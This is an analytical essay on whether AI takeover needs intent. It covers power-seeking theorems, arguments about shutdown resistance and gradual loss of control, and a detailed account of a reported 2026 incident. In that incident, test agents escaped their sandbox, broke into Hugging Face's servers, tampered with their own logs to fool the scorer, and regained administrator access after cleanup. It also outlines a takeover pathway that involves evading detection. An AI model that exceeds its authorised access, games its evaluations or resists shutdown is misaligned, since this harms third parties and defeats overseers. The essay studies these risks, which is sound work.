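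For example, suppose a system can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. All four outcomes are permanent. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and ties are negligibly rare, then each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four require staying on, so a system that always chooses the outcome with the highest reward will stay on in three cases out of four.

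The same result holds even if the rewards aren't random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of those the largest reward is reached by staying on. Turner and colleagues use much the same method. They shuffle which states receive a given set of rewards and see which action is optimal more often.

If staying on can lead to n outcomes, the proportion becomes n/(n + 1). In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with one "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other outcomes. If there were 1,000 of them, avoiding the ghost would be optimal for 99.9 per cent of the possible assignments, most of which are unrelated to the game's normal scoring.

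Turner and colleagues define the power of a position, roughly, as the reward an agent could get from it by acting optimally, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, being switched off is worth 0.5 on average, and a choice of three outcomes is worth 0.75. An action counts as power-seeking under their definition if it leads to positions with more power.

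Having more possible futures helps a system only if it can choose the one it prefers. If staying on led to one of the three outcomes at random, its expected reward would also be 0.5, and it would beat being switched off only half the time. The system also has to care about rewards beyond the next one. If it considered only its next reward, and the next states on both paths had rewards from the same distribution, it would be as likely to accept being switched off as to stay on.

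### What the theorem leaves open

Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power. The theorem covers only optimal policies, which training rarely produces for complicated tasks. It also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, which is usually not possible outside games.

Designers also choose rewards deliberately rather than shuffling them. In six of the 24 assignments in the example, the best outcome is being switched off, and a designer could choose one of those. The theorem shows that such rewards are a minority, but we can infer little from that about how often careful designers will find them, because a minority can still be easy to pick out. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect that it may be hard to find ones that never encourage harmful power-seeking.

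An optimal agent sometimes does better with less power. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a position from which it can reach any of three outcomes, or take a more direct route that leads to only two of them. The first position has more power (0.75, against about 0.67 for the direct route). But two times in three, the best outcome is one of the two on the direct route, so that route is optimal and going through the first position would be a detour.

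The theorem also doesn't address whether an agent with more power leaves people with less. The four-outcome example includes no people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they haven't proved when this would happen.

The theorem does not require intent either. A policy can be a table that lists an action for each state. The agent could look up the action without predicting anything and still count as seeking power because of where the action leads. Somebody may have done the planning when working out the table in advance, or trial and error may have produced the table without any planning.

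Something like this may have happened in an OpenAI experiment that Carlsmith describes. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out. The seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders learned to take the ramps away first. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning the players did. But the experiment shows that training a system for another goal can teach it to take control of useful objects, at least when, as here, nobody is trying to discourage it.

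### Why keeping control may require planning

The best reason to think that a takeover requires intent is that people fight back. Nuclear contamination, as Carlsmith says, is hard to clean up and hard to contain, but it isn't *trying* to spread or to resist being cleaned up. Similarly, a system that doesn't seek power can do great harm with the power it already has, but it won't try to keep that power when people try to take it away. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became an existential catastrophe.

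He concentrates on AI systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness* means that this model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

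AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. To be strategically aware, a system would have to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and use those predictions in its plans.

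A system can have these properties even if no single program in it does. In one of Carlsmith's examples, one program proposes business plans, another predicts their earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth divides up the work. None of these programs pursues the company's long-term profit, but the combination does. Checking each program for an intention could therefore miss one that only the whole system has.

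Carlsmith says that power-seeking looks like the most important route to catastrophe, but he doesn't say that takeover is impossible without planning. One can extend his argument into a case that planning is necessary. People who want an environment back can keep changing their methods, such as by patching the software, cutting the network cables, turning off the electricity or replacing every machine. A system with fixed responses will survive only the methods those responses happen to defeat. To survive the rest, a system has to predict what people will try and act first.

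Suppose that people have 20 ways to remove the system, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the system survives all 20 with probability 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. If the system's planning cuts each chance to 1 per cent, its probability of survival rises to about 82 per cent. The real chances are unknown and wouldn't be independent, but the calculation shows why a system relying on luck is unlikely to survive repeated attempts to remove it.

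Trial and error is little help to a system that exists in only one place. It can't learn from being switched off, because it won't be running afterward, so it has to foresee the danger the first time.

### Things that last without planning

This argument has to account for things that have outlasted determined opponents without any foresight. The Conficker worm stayed on nearly a million machines for years, and antibiotic-resistant bacteria have survived treatment by doctors, who can plan. Rabbits may be a harder case, because they occupied a large environment that people were using. Settlers released them in Australia in the nineteenth century, and they have since survived fences, poison and two viruses introduced to kill them.

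But all of these had protections that a system in a single data centre would lack. They existed in large numbers over a wide area, so a method that removed most of them still left some to spread again. People also didn't fight them as hard as they could have. Doctors have to spare the patient, and most of Conficker's victims didn't know they had it. Australia could presumably get rid of its rabbits by destroying their habitat, but nobody wants to do that.

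An intruder can therefore persist without foresight. But in none of these cases did the intruder hold an environment so completely that people could no longer run it. Farmers still farm in Australia, and hospitals still run their wards. The argument that planning is necessary still applies to a harder task, keeping an entire environment from people who know they have lost it and will go to great lengths to get it back. No historical case of unplanned spread seems to be an example of this, though there is no proof that it couldn't happen.

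A program's author can supply the foresight by building in defences beforehand, as Conficker's did. Even a program without goals might be prepared for most of what its opponents would try if its author were thorough enough, but it would become vulnerable when people thought of something new.

A system that does its own planning might lock administrators out of a few servers only because they would stop it from finishing a calculation. If those servers happened to run a country's payments, the system would gain far more control than it had sought when it planned the lockout.

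### Goals that depend on permission

In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry argues that the convergence thesis tacitly assumes an evolved kind of goal. Living things have to stay alive in almost every situation, so their goals persist from one situation to the next. A chess program's goal is confined to one game, or even one move, and no chess program resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. Boudry thinks designers should give all AI systems similarly limited goals, to be pursued only while the systems are running and subject to further instructions. Designers might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero.

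*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, takes the chess example further. A chess program searches through possible moves, and its goal has no meaning outside them. More computing power would let it search more moves, but torturing a grandmaster isn't a move. This is a good reason not to fear chess programs. But the post also grants that if people taught chess to a military drone that could kill, they shouldn't be surprised if it killed its opponent. An AI agent with a command line is closer to the drone, since it can try any command the computer accepts. Some such agents broke into real systems in 2026.

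Boudry's conditional goals are a more serious answer because they could also apply to an agent. Carlsmith agrees that they are possible. An advanced version of his grid system might plan carefully to favour town A and never consider a plan that involved seizing power. Training might well teach such a habit, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see. But the system would have to understand that more power would help, yet reliably ignore this. Carlsmith calls this "a delicate dance". People rarely consider murder when they make plans, but he thinks this is partly because murder would rarely get them what they want.

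The zero-reward rule shows one way the habit could fail. Suppose a system has earned 40 points and expects another 10 if it stays on. If it accepts being switched off, it keeps the 40. If it resists, it ends up with 50 if nobody notices and nothing if someone does. A system that maximises its expected points would resist whenever the chance of detection is below 20 per cent, so the rule would discourage only resistance that people are likely to notice.

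Bengio describes a related problem in which a system learns to cheat. Its main goal might become continuing to receive its reward, and the rules its designers built in might count for little in comparison. Boudry could fairly respond that nobody should build a system that maximises points in this way. That is good advice for designers, but it doesn't show that training will give a system the conditions they had in mind. The convergence thesis doesn't depend on anyone deliberately designing a machine to resist its makers.

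The objection does show, though, that a system won't automatically seek control just because it has a goal, or even because it plans well. Whether it does depends on what the goal covers, how long it lasts and whether human permission is part of it. A system that really did treat a shutdown order as the end of its task would gain nothing by preventing one.

### Would a capable system know what people meant?

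Loosemore objects that many takeover stories are self-contradictory. In the "maverick nanny" example of his title, people tell an AI system to make humanity happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He asks how a system could be intelligent enough to overpower the human race and still believe that benevolence means putting everyone on a drip. He says we would question the sanity of a person who suggested it.

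Loosemore also argues that such a system would know its reasoning can go wrong, because some of its concepts would be vague, some of its information out of date, and some of its calculations cut short. When its programmers protested that they had not intended the drip, it would have good evidence of a mistake. It could dismiss them only by treating its conclusions as infallible, which would conflict with what it knew about itself. He expects the system to notice this conflict and redesign itself to be safe.

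The usual reply is that understanding an instruction is different from being motivated to follow it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what Parliament meant by a rule and use that knowledge to find a way around it. Bostrom makes the same point about machines when he claims that intelligence and goals vary independently. The system would learn from the programmers' protest that it wasn't doing what they meant, but by its own standard this would be a mistake only if its goal was to do what they meant. A system with some other goal would also judge any proposed redesign by that goal, and would probably reject a redesign that replaced the goal.

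Designers could try to close this gap by making the system check with them. Loosemore quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who likes the idea but warns that a system told to satisfy its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore reasonably asks why a system that has to check before it acts would rewire anyone before checking. His answer works if the check blocks every action until someone approves it, but not if approval is just one more thing for the system to maximise. Yudkowsky adds that an instruction to "do what I mean" is also code, and programmers can get it wrong like any other code.

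Loosemore hasn't shown that a capable system would be safe, but he is probably right that it would know when people objected to what it was doing. To keep control of an environment that people were trying to take back, a planning system would have to predict their objections and their next moves, which it could hardly do while believing that they approved. If such a system took over, it might have started from a badly worded instruction, but by the time it was locking people out, it would know that they wanted it to stop.

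## What were AI agents trying to do when they broke into real systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of what the agents did as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Every computer worm that escaped its makers had at least been written to spread, but no person wanted this break-in. It therefore tests the claim that somebody must intend to gain control if the system doesn't.

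Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

### Impossible tasks and a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to reach a hidden piece of data called a flag. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, and OpenAI found 198 tasks (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved.

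OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its products to find out the most its models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate. But they all installed software from the same internal repository.

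In May, during training, agents had discovered that they could leave notes for one another in the repository. One that needed a missing file wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In late June, agents gained administrator access to the repository. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents' traffic brought the repository down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July.

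By the next afternoon, agents were leaving messages again. One agent that had decided its task was impossible then started a new message board by asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 more messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

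The agents also organised themselves. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and some agents that took them passed parts of the work to others. The agents developed conventions for pausing jobs and vetoing each other's plans, though they didn't always follow them. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people.

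### From the test to Hugging Face

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Submitting these flags would have earned them full marks. But they had been told they would fail if they used any route except the intended flaw, and they expected the scorer to check because of a paper they had read about ExploitGym. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not included.

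Some of the agents thought that Hugging Face might store records of other test runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal files that should have been private. After another agent reproduced this, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in.

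That afternoon an agent began running its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access across several clusters of machines. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI reported that they downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

The attack had mostly stopped before Hugging Face locked the agents out. At about 1.30 am on 12 July, a large number of agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the model was probably its own.

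### Answers, or the examiner?

OpenAI says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Hugging Face's investigators had also concluded that the attacker was looking for solutions, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a later analysis that compares the accounts. Wijk and colleagues disagree, and think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

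Their best evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 am on 11 July, the busiest hour for joining. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and an AI model sorted the reasons they gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
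| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave several reasons, so OpenAI's explanation is not entirely wrong. The same model classified about 60 per cent of the agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. These categories overlap, because an agent might want another run's records either to copy its answer or to see how the scorer had treated it.

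The scorer explanation is still better, because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the answers kept going. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident, mentions reports that agents kept probing Hugging Face after obtaining the answer key. *Deviant Machines* also cites an OpenAI account much closer to Wijk's. OpenAI says that most agents already had the right flag but believed the scorer would require proof of the right method, and it calls the result "a failed metagame".

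Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' prompt. Wijk and colleagues describe the prompt only in general terms. Its exact wording would be useful to know, because a stern warning about disqualification might explain much of the agents' preoccupation with the scorer.

### Joining in, and holding back

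The agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to check between 10 and 30 transcripts for agents that had decided the attack was part of their task, and found none. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90 per cent joined it.

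A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using its stolen access but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset through an account it had broken into, and a fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). The agents seem to have had scruples about some actions, such as sending a deceptive email, but not about others that were at least as bad, such as the break-in itself. Hardly any agents considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

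Late in their runs, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might show the others how the scorer worked. Other agents pressured them to do so, and one with much of its budget left gave in after being urged to sacrifice itself. Loyalty may not explain why many of them volunteered, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway and thought they had little to lose. One of them reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

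OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks the agents cooperated because that habit carried over to unapproved channels. It also found cases in training where agents scored better by using improvised channels.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports a later experiment in which listing a shared message board in one line of a configuration file was enough to get agents coordinating on it. In the comparison runs, the board was still there but the line listed a read-only copy of the software repository instead, and the difference in coordination was statistically significant (p = 0.0003). The experiment did not reproduce the trade in stolen access, because none of the 233 agents that held a key ever opened the board.

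### How good is the evidence?

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access for outside investigators, including to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. They estimate that their data covers a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. But they spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, too little time for anyone to read all the material, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words) each.

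They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They had no time to check the classification of motives carefully, so a figure such as 97 out of 100 is much less exact than it looks. The large gap between the scorer and helping other agents probably reflects a real difference, but the gap of eight between the first two rows may not.

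OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. In a footnote, the investigators admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

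The sample of 100 also includes only agents that joined in the morning, before any agent had run commands on Hugging Face's systems. Agents that joined later, when the board was full of news about new access, could have had other reasons for joining.

### Control as a means

The agents were trying to pass a test, and they sought administrator access because they thought it would help. On the levels of purpose, they sought control as a means, and they intended to gain it because they couldn't read a server's private files without breaking in. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* makes the same point about the victim, Hugging Face, which was a "shortcut" and otherwise of no interest to the agents.

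But that describes an agent with a plan, and many of these agents barely had one. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often couldn't explain how attacking Hugging Face would help, and hoped to come across something interesting. Two-thirds of the sample wanted infrastructure or login details in general. One agent reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that acquiring general capabilities could be useful for its peers. This is close to the convergence thesis's prediction that a system will gather resources before it knows what they are for.

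The behavior could also be a habit from training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post on a practice website with a timestamp of midday on 22 April 2025. The website had no setting for this. The agent eventually took administrator control of the machine and used it to change the timestamp, and the training process rewarded it. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. After enough such experience, an agent might try to get administrator access whenever it was stuck, without working out each time how the access would help.

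It's hard to tell from transcripts which explanation is right, and both might be. Neither involves wanting control for its own sake. The published accounts don't report any agent that aimed to dominate Hugging Face as a company, let alone people in general. This is only limited reassurance, because Wijk's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

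### Did the agents hold anything?

At Hugging Face, the agents didn't hold anything for long. When the company cancelled the stolen login details, the remaining agents mostly didn't resist. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another told the board that its login details no longer worked. The coordinators had stopped running by then, so this isn't a fair test of what the whole group would have done.

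OpenAI rebuilt its own repository on 6 July, but agents were leaving messages there two days later and had regained administrator access by 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left, used it to regain administrator access, and then took control of a connected cluster. The next day OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 25 July it stopped all use of the research model.

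That was not a takeover in the sense used here, since OpenAI regained control of its systems within a week of understanding what was happening. But OpenAI had already tried once and failed without realising it. No agent had to plan the problem's return on 8 July. OpenAI had erased the notes, but it then ran new agents on a model trained during the weeks when the notes existed, and erasing them couldn't change what the model had learned. An environment might therefore be hard to regain control of, even if nothing inside is trying to stay, because the people cleaning it keep bringing the problem back in.

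### Other break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest such incident of the summer. Cal Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* mentions that Anthropic's system gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and that a Meta agent got into another company's servers through a flaw in that company's service. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR has documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly went against what developers or users wanted.

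Much less is public about why these agents did what they did. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated for the "motives" behind them. The Hugging Face case is so far the only one with close to enough published reasoning to debate motives.

### Cheating, not rebellion?

OpenAI classifies the incident as reward hacking. In its view, this familiar problem led to a break-in because of a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that hardly ever gave up, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. OpenAI also stresses that the agents ran without its usual safeguards.

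The *Infosecurity Magazine* article lists conditions that make unintended hacking more likely, and ExploitGym met all of them. The intended task was hard or impossible. Only the final answer counted. The agents had a wide range of tools, and the score took no account of harm to anyone else. (The agents wrongly believed that the second condition didn't hold, which is how Hugging Face came into it.)

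Newport goes further and objects to the idea of agents "going rogue". He describes this kind of agent as a loop in which a program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and prompts the model again. The model produces text that plausibly follows from what came before, and stealing the answers is a plausible next step in a story about a hacking test. Newport compares running such a system unsupervised for days to strapping a garden strimmer to a dog. If the dog jumps the fence and wrecks some cars, whoever attached the strimmer is to blame.

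Newport is right about where the blame lies, and nothing in the investigations contradicts his view that the agents had no secret agenda. His explanation that their output is unpredictable is less convincing. Unpredictable agents should go off in many directions, but about 700 of these worked on the same target, shared what they found, and built on it for days. OpenAI's own review suggests they did so because training had rewarded some of this behaviour, which would make it more predictable than Newport allows.

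Calling the attack reward hacking also doesn't limit what the agents might break into. The term describes how they went after their score, and they could commit a serious break-in while doing so, just as a student could burgle an examiner's house to cheat on an exam.

### Halfway to a takeover?

Cotra, one of the three investigators, was far more alarmed. In her own essay, she compared the attack with the reward hacking known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. She felt that the Hugging Face incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover, because more agents were involved, they cooperated better, their cheating was more ambitious, and they put more effort into deception.

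In the takeover Cotra describes, agents would first set up a hidden operation on the AI company's own computers and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. They would then draw in newer and more capable models as the company built them. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the hidden group would come to control how the company developed AI, and by that time governments and armies might depend on the company's systems. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, but she was not predicting a takeover by then.

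The events at OpenAI make the first step easier to believe. Agents kept returning to a system the company thought it had cleaned, and the company didn't know they had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. But "halfway" is a judgement about how the incident felt, and there is no agreed scale to check it against. The second half might also be much harder. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra accepts that they made little effort to hide from people or plan for the long term. They would have had to do both to keep control of a company whose staff were trying to remove them.

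After the same attack, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero". Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is a personal estimate and that the incident provides no rate from which to calculate one. The same caution applies to Cotra's estimate.

### A normal accident?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the attack as something that complex technology will occasionally produce. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the phrase "normal accident" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that in some systems small failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the parts depend on each other so closely that the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Even perfect management,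 in his view, would not prevent every such accident.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* describes several kinds of misbehaviour, some of them not especially serious alone, that followed from one another over thousands of runs. An agent writes a file where it shouldn't, another notices it and asks for help, a third posts a working attack, and a fourth uses it. Safety tests usually look for one kind of bad behaviour in one agent, so they could miss all of this.

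But Perrow's theory is about accidents that good management can't prevent, and OpenAI could have prevented this one. The person on call could have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The agents also differed from Perrow's examples, such as a stuck valve in a power station, because they searched for faults and combined them on purpose.

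Perrow thought that society should redesign or abandon some of the technologies that produce such accidents. The Foundation draws a less drastic lesson, that an accident with limited damage is a chance to prepare for deliberate attacks, as the Morris worm was in 1988. The worm led the authorities to announce the first computer emergency response team within weeks, although a working international network of such teams took well over a decade to build.

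### Is it 1988 again?

Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, called the break-in the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm. Both got into other people's computers on a scale that nobody had planned, and both did little damage compared with what they might have done. Both also revealed weaknesses in a network that they weren't meant to attack.

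The comparison gets weaker when it comes to what the intruders could do:

| | Morris worm, 1988 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to get in? | Its author | The agents, but no person |
| What spread? | Copies of the program | Stolen access and ways of using it, while the agents kept running at OpenAI |
| What happened when a route failed? | The worm tried the next on a fixed list | Agents looked for new routes and told the others |
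| How did copies affect each other? | They slowed each other down | They divided the work |
| How did people find out? | Infected machines slowed down within hours | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its agents a week later |

These differences make the objection to the comparison a serious one. People stopped the worm by reading its code and blocking the few things it could do. That wouldn't have worked for long against agents that could find flaws nobody knew about and pass them on. OpenAI similarly thinks other organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive whom the Foundation quotes, was troubled that an "ecology" of agents had operated undetected for weeks. He was more worried about people who will set up such groups deliberately and give them every advantage.

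The comparison works better as a warning about carelessness than as a guide to defence, and it needs care as evidence about intent. OpenAI had trained its model to hack, persist and cooperate, but no person wanted the 2026 break-in. The agents chose it. The attack on Hugging Face is therefore good evidence that a serious break-in doesn't need a human who intends it, but not that one can happen when nothing is seeking control. By the afternoon of 11 July, several hundred agents were seeking control of Hugging Face's servers, even if they only wanted to find out how their test would be marked.

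## Can people lose control when no system seeks it?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to break into its servers because nobody had given them access. But businesses and governments routinely give AI systems decisions to make, such as which goods to order or which benefit claims to investigate. If people hand over enough decisions and can't take them back, they will have lost control even though no system sought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and lacking a single defining event.

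### How a decision becomes hard to take back

Competition could lead people to start handing control to AI systems, even if no system seeks it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to become faster and better than people at choosing investments and managing supplies. A firm that insists on close human oversight would then lose business to one that doesn't. States would face similar pressure from rival states, especially in defence. A government might also like AI officials because, as long as it can control them, they don't take bribes or build a following of their own.

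Checking the decisions then gets harder. A system may make thousands of them an hour, or base them on more data than anyone could read. People may still sign them off, but a signature doesn't always mean much. Chin and colleagues describe a promotion that Starbucks ran in South Korea in May 2026 for a tumbler called a "tank", on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. An AI tool had allegedly written the slogan, which many people took as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and some of them signed without opening the attachments. (The slogan itself was reportedly added later, and nobody sent it for approval.)

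Meanwhile, people lose the ability to do the work themselves. Chin and colleagues cite trials by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. A short experiment with fractions is weak evidence about what happens to a profession over ten years. Kulveit and colleagues think skills could start to decline before AI takes over a job, because firms and students will stop investing in a skill once they expect it to become worthless.

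### Two firms that cannot stop alone

Suppose that two wholesalers, Ash and Birch, sell fruit and vegetables to the same shops. Each employs 40 buyers and makes a profit of £10 million a year. An AI system becomes available that can order the same goods more cheaply. The firms' yearly profits, in millions of pounds, would be:

| | Birch keeps its buyers | Birch uses the system |
|---|---|---|
| Ash keeps its buyers | Ash 10, Birch 10 | Ash 4, Birch 14 |
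| Ash uses the system | Ash 14, Birch 4 | Ash 10, Birch 10 |

Ash makes more money with the system whatever Birch does. It makes £14 million instead of £10 million if Birch doesn't adopt the system, and £10 million instead of £4 million if Birch does. The same is true for Birch, so both firms adopt it. Competition then passes the savings on to the shops, and each firm makes £10 million again. So far, fruit is cheaper and nobody is much worse off.

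At first, a buyer approves every order. Each firm places 4,000 orders a day. Checking them at two minutes each takes 133 hours, or about 17 people working eight-hour days. Prices change by the minute, so a firm that skips the check gets better deals. Ash starts checking only large orders, and later only those the system flags as unusual. Birch does the same.

The buyers now have little to do, and about a fifth of them leave each year. Neither firm replaces them, since it would be paying a new buyer for very little work. After four years each firm has about 16 buyers left, too few to go back to approving every order, let alone placing them all.

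Ash's directors then find out the system has dropped nearly all the small farms Ash used to buy from, because small farms are slow to confirm orders. The directors would like to go back to human buyers. If Ash did this alone, its profit would fall from £10 million to £4 million, before the cost of hiring and training. If both firms agreed to go back, each would still make £10 million, though the shops would pay more. But either firm could then make £14 million by breaking the agreement, and competition law might well forbid such an agreement between rivals. A government could impose the change on both firms if it was willing to raise food prices and keep out foreign wholesalers that use the system.

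Each step made sense for the firm that took it, and the ordering system never tried to stay in use. But the example depends on the invented profits. If keeping human buyers cost Ash only a little, it could afford to keep enough of them as insurance.

### What have the directors lost?

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They list four ways of losing it, and the directors have experienced all four.

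One way to lose control is to become unable to set goals, or to change them when circumstances change. Ash's directors can still say that they want to buy from small farms, but this isn't a realistic goal while Birch uses the system. They might lose more of their ability to set goals if they also asked an AI system to write the firm's strategy. Chin and colleagues warn that such systems tend to favour what is easy to measure, such as revenue and market share. The firm's official goals could then come to differ from what its owners care about, even if no single decision was clearly wrong.

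People can also lose control when the control loop breaks. To control something, they have to keep observing it, deciding what to do and acting. The directors received figures on costs and late deliveries but none on the farms, so they found out too late what was happening there. The system made the decisions, and the only quick action left to the directors was to switch it off, which would have emptied the shops.

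They also have too little capacity to respond, because checking alone takes 17 buyers and they have 16. Chin and colleagues distinguish what an organisation *can* do from what it *will* do. Sixteen buyers could easily check the orders that affect small farms, so some of this loss comes from how the directors use their remaining staff.

Finally, parts of an organisation can work against each other even when each does what the directors asked. For example, Ash's ordering system cuts costs by dropping small farms, while Ash's sales staff promise the shops local produce.

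One failure can often fit several of these descriptions. Chin and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. The seal lacked the capacity to cope with the cold, but NASA's goal of launching frequently also conflicted with its goal of launching safely. The description matters because each one suggests a different repair. Hiring more buyers would give Ash more capacity, but the directors still wouldn't receive any figures about the farms.

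### Programs that react to each other

Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until the price of one book passed $23 million. Simple rules can produce this. Suppose one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always charges 25 per cent more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $23 million after 62 rounds, even though neither program aims for a high price. The harm was slight because either seller could have typed in a sensible price.

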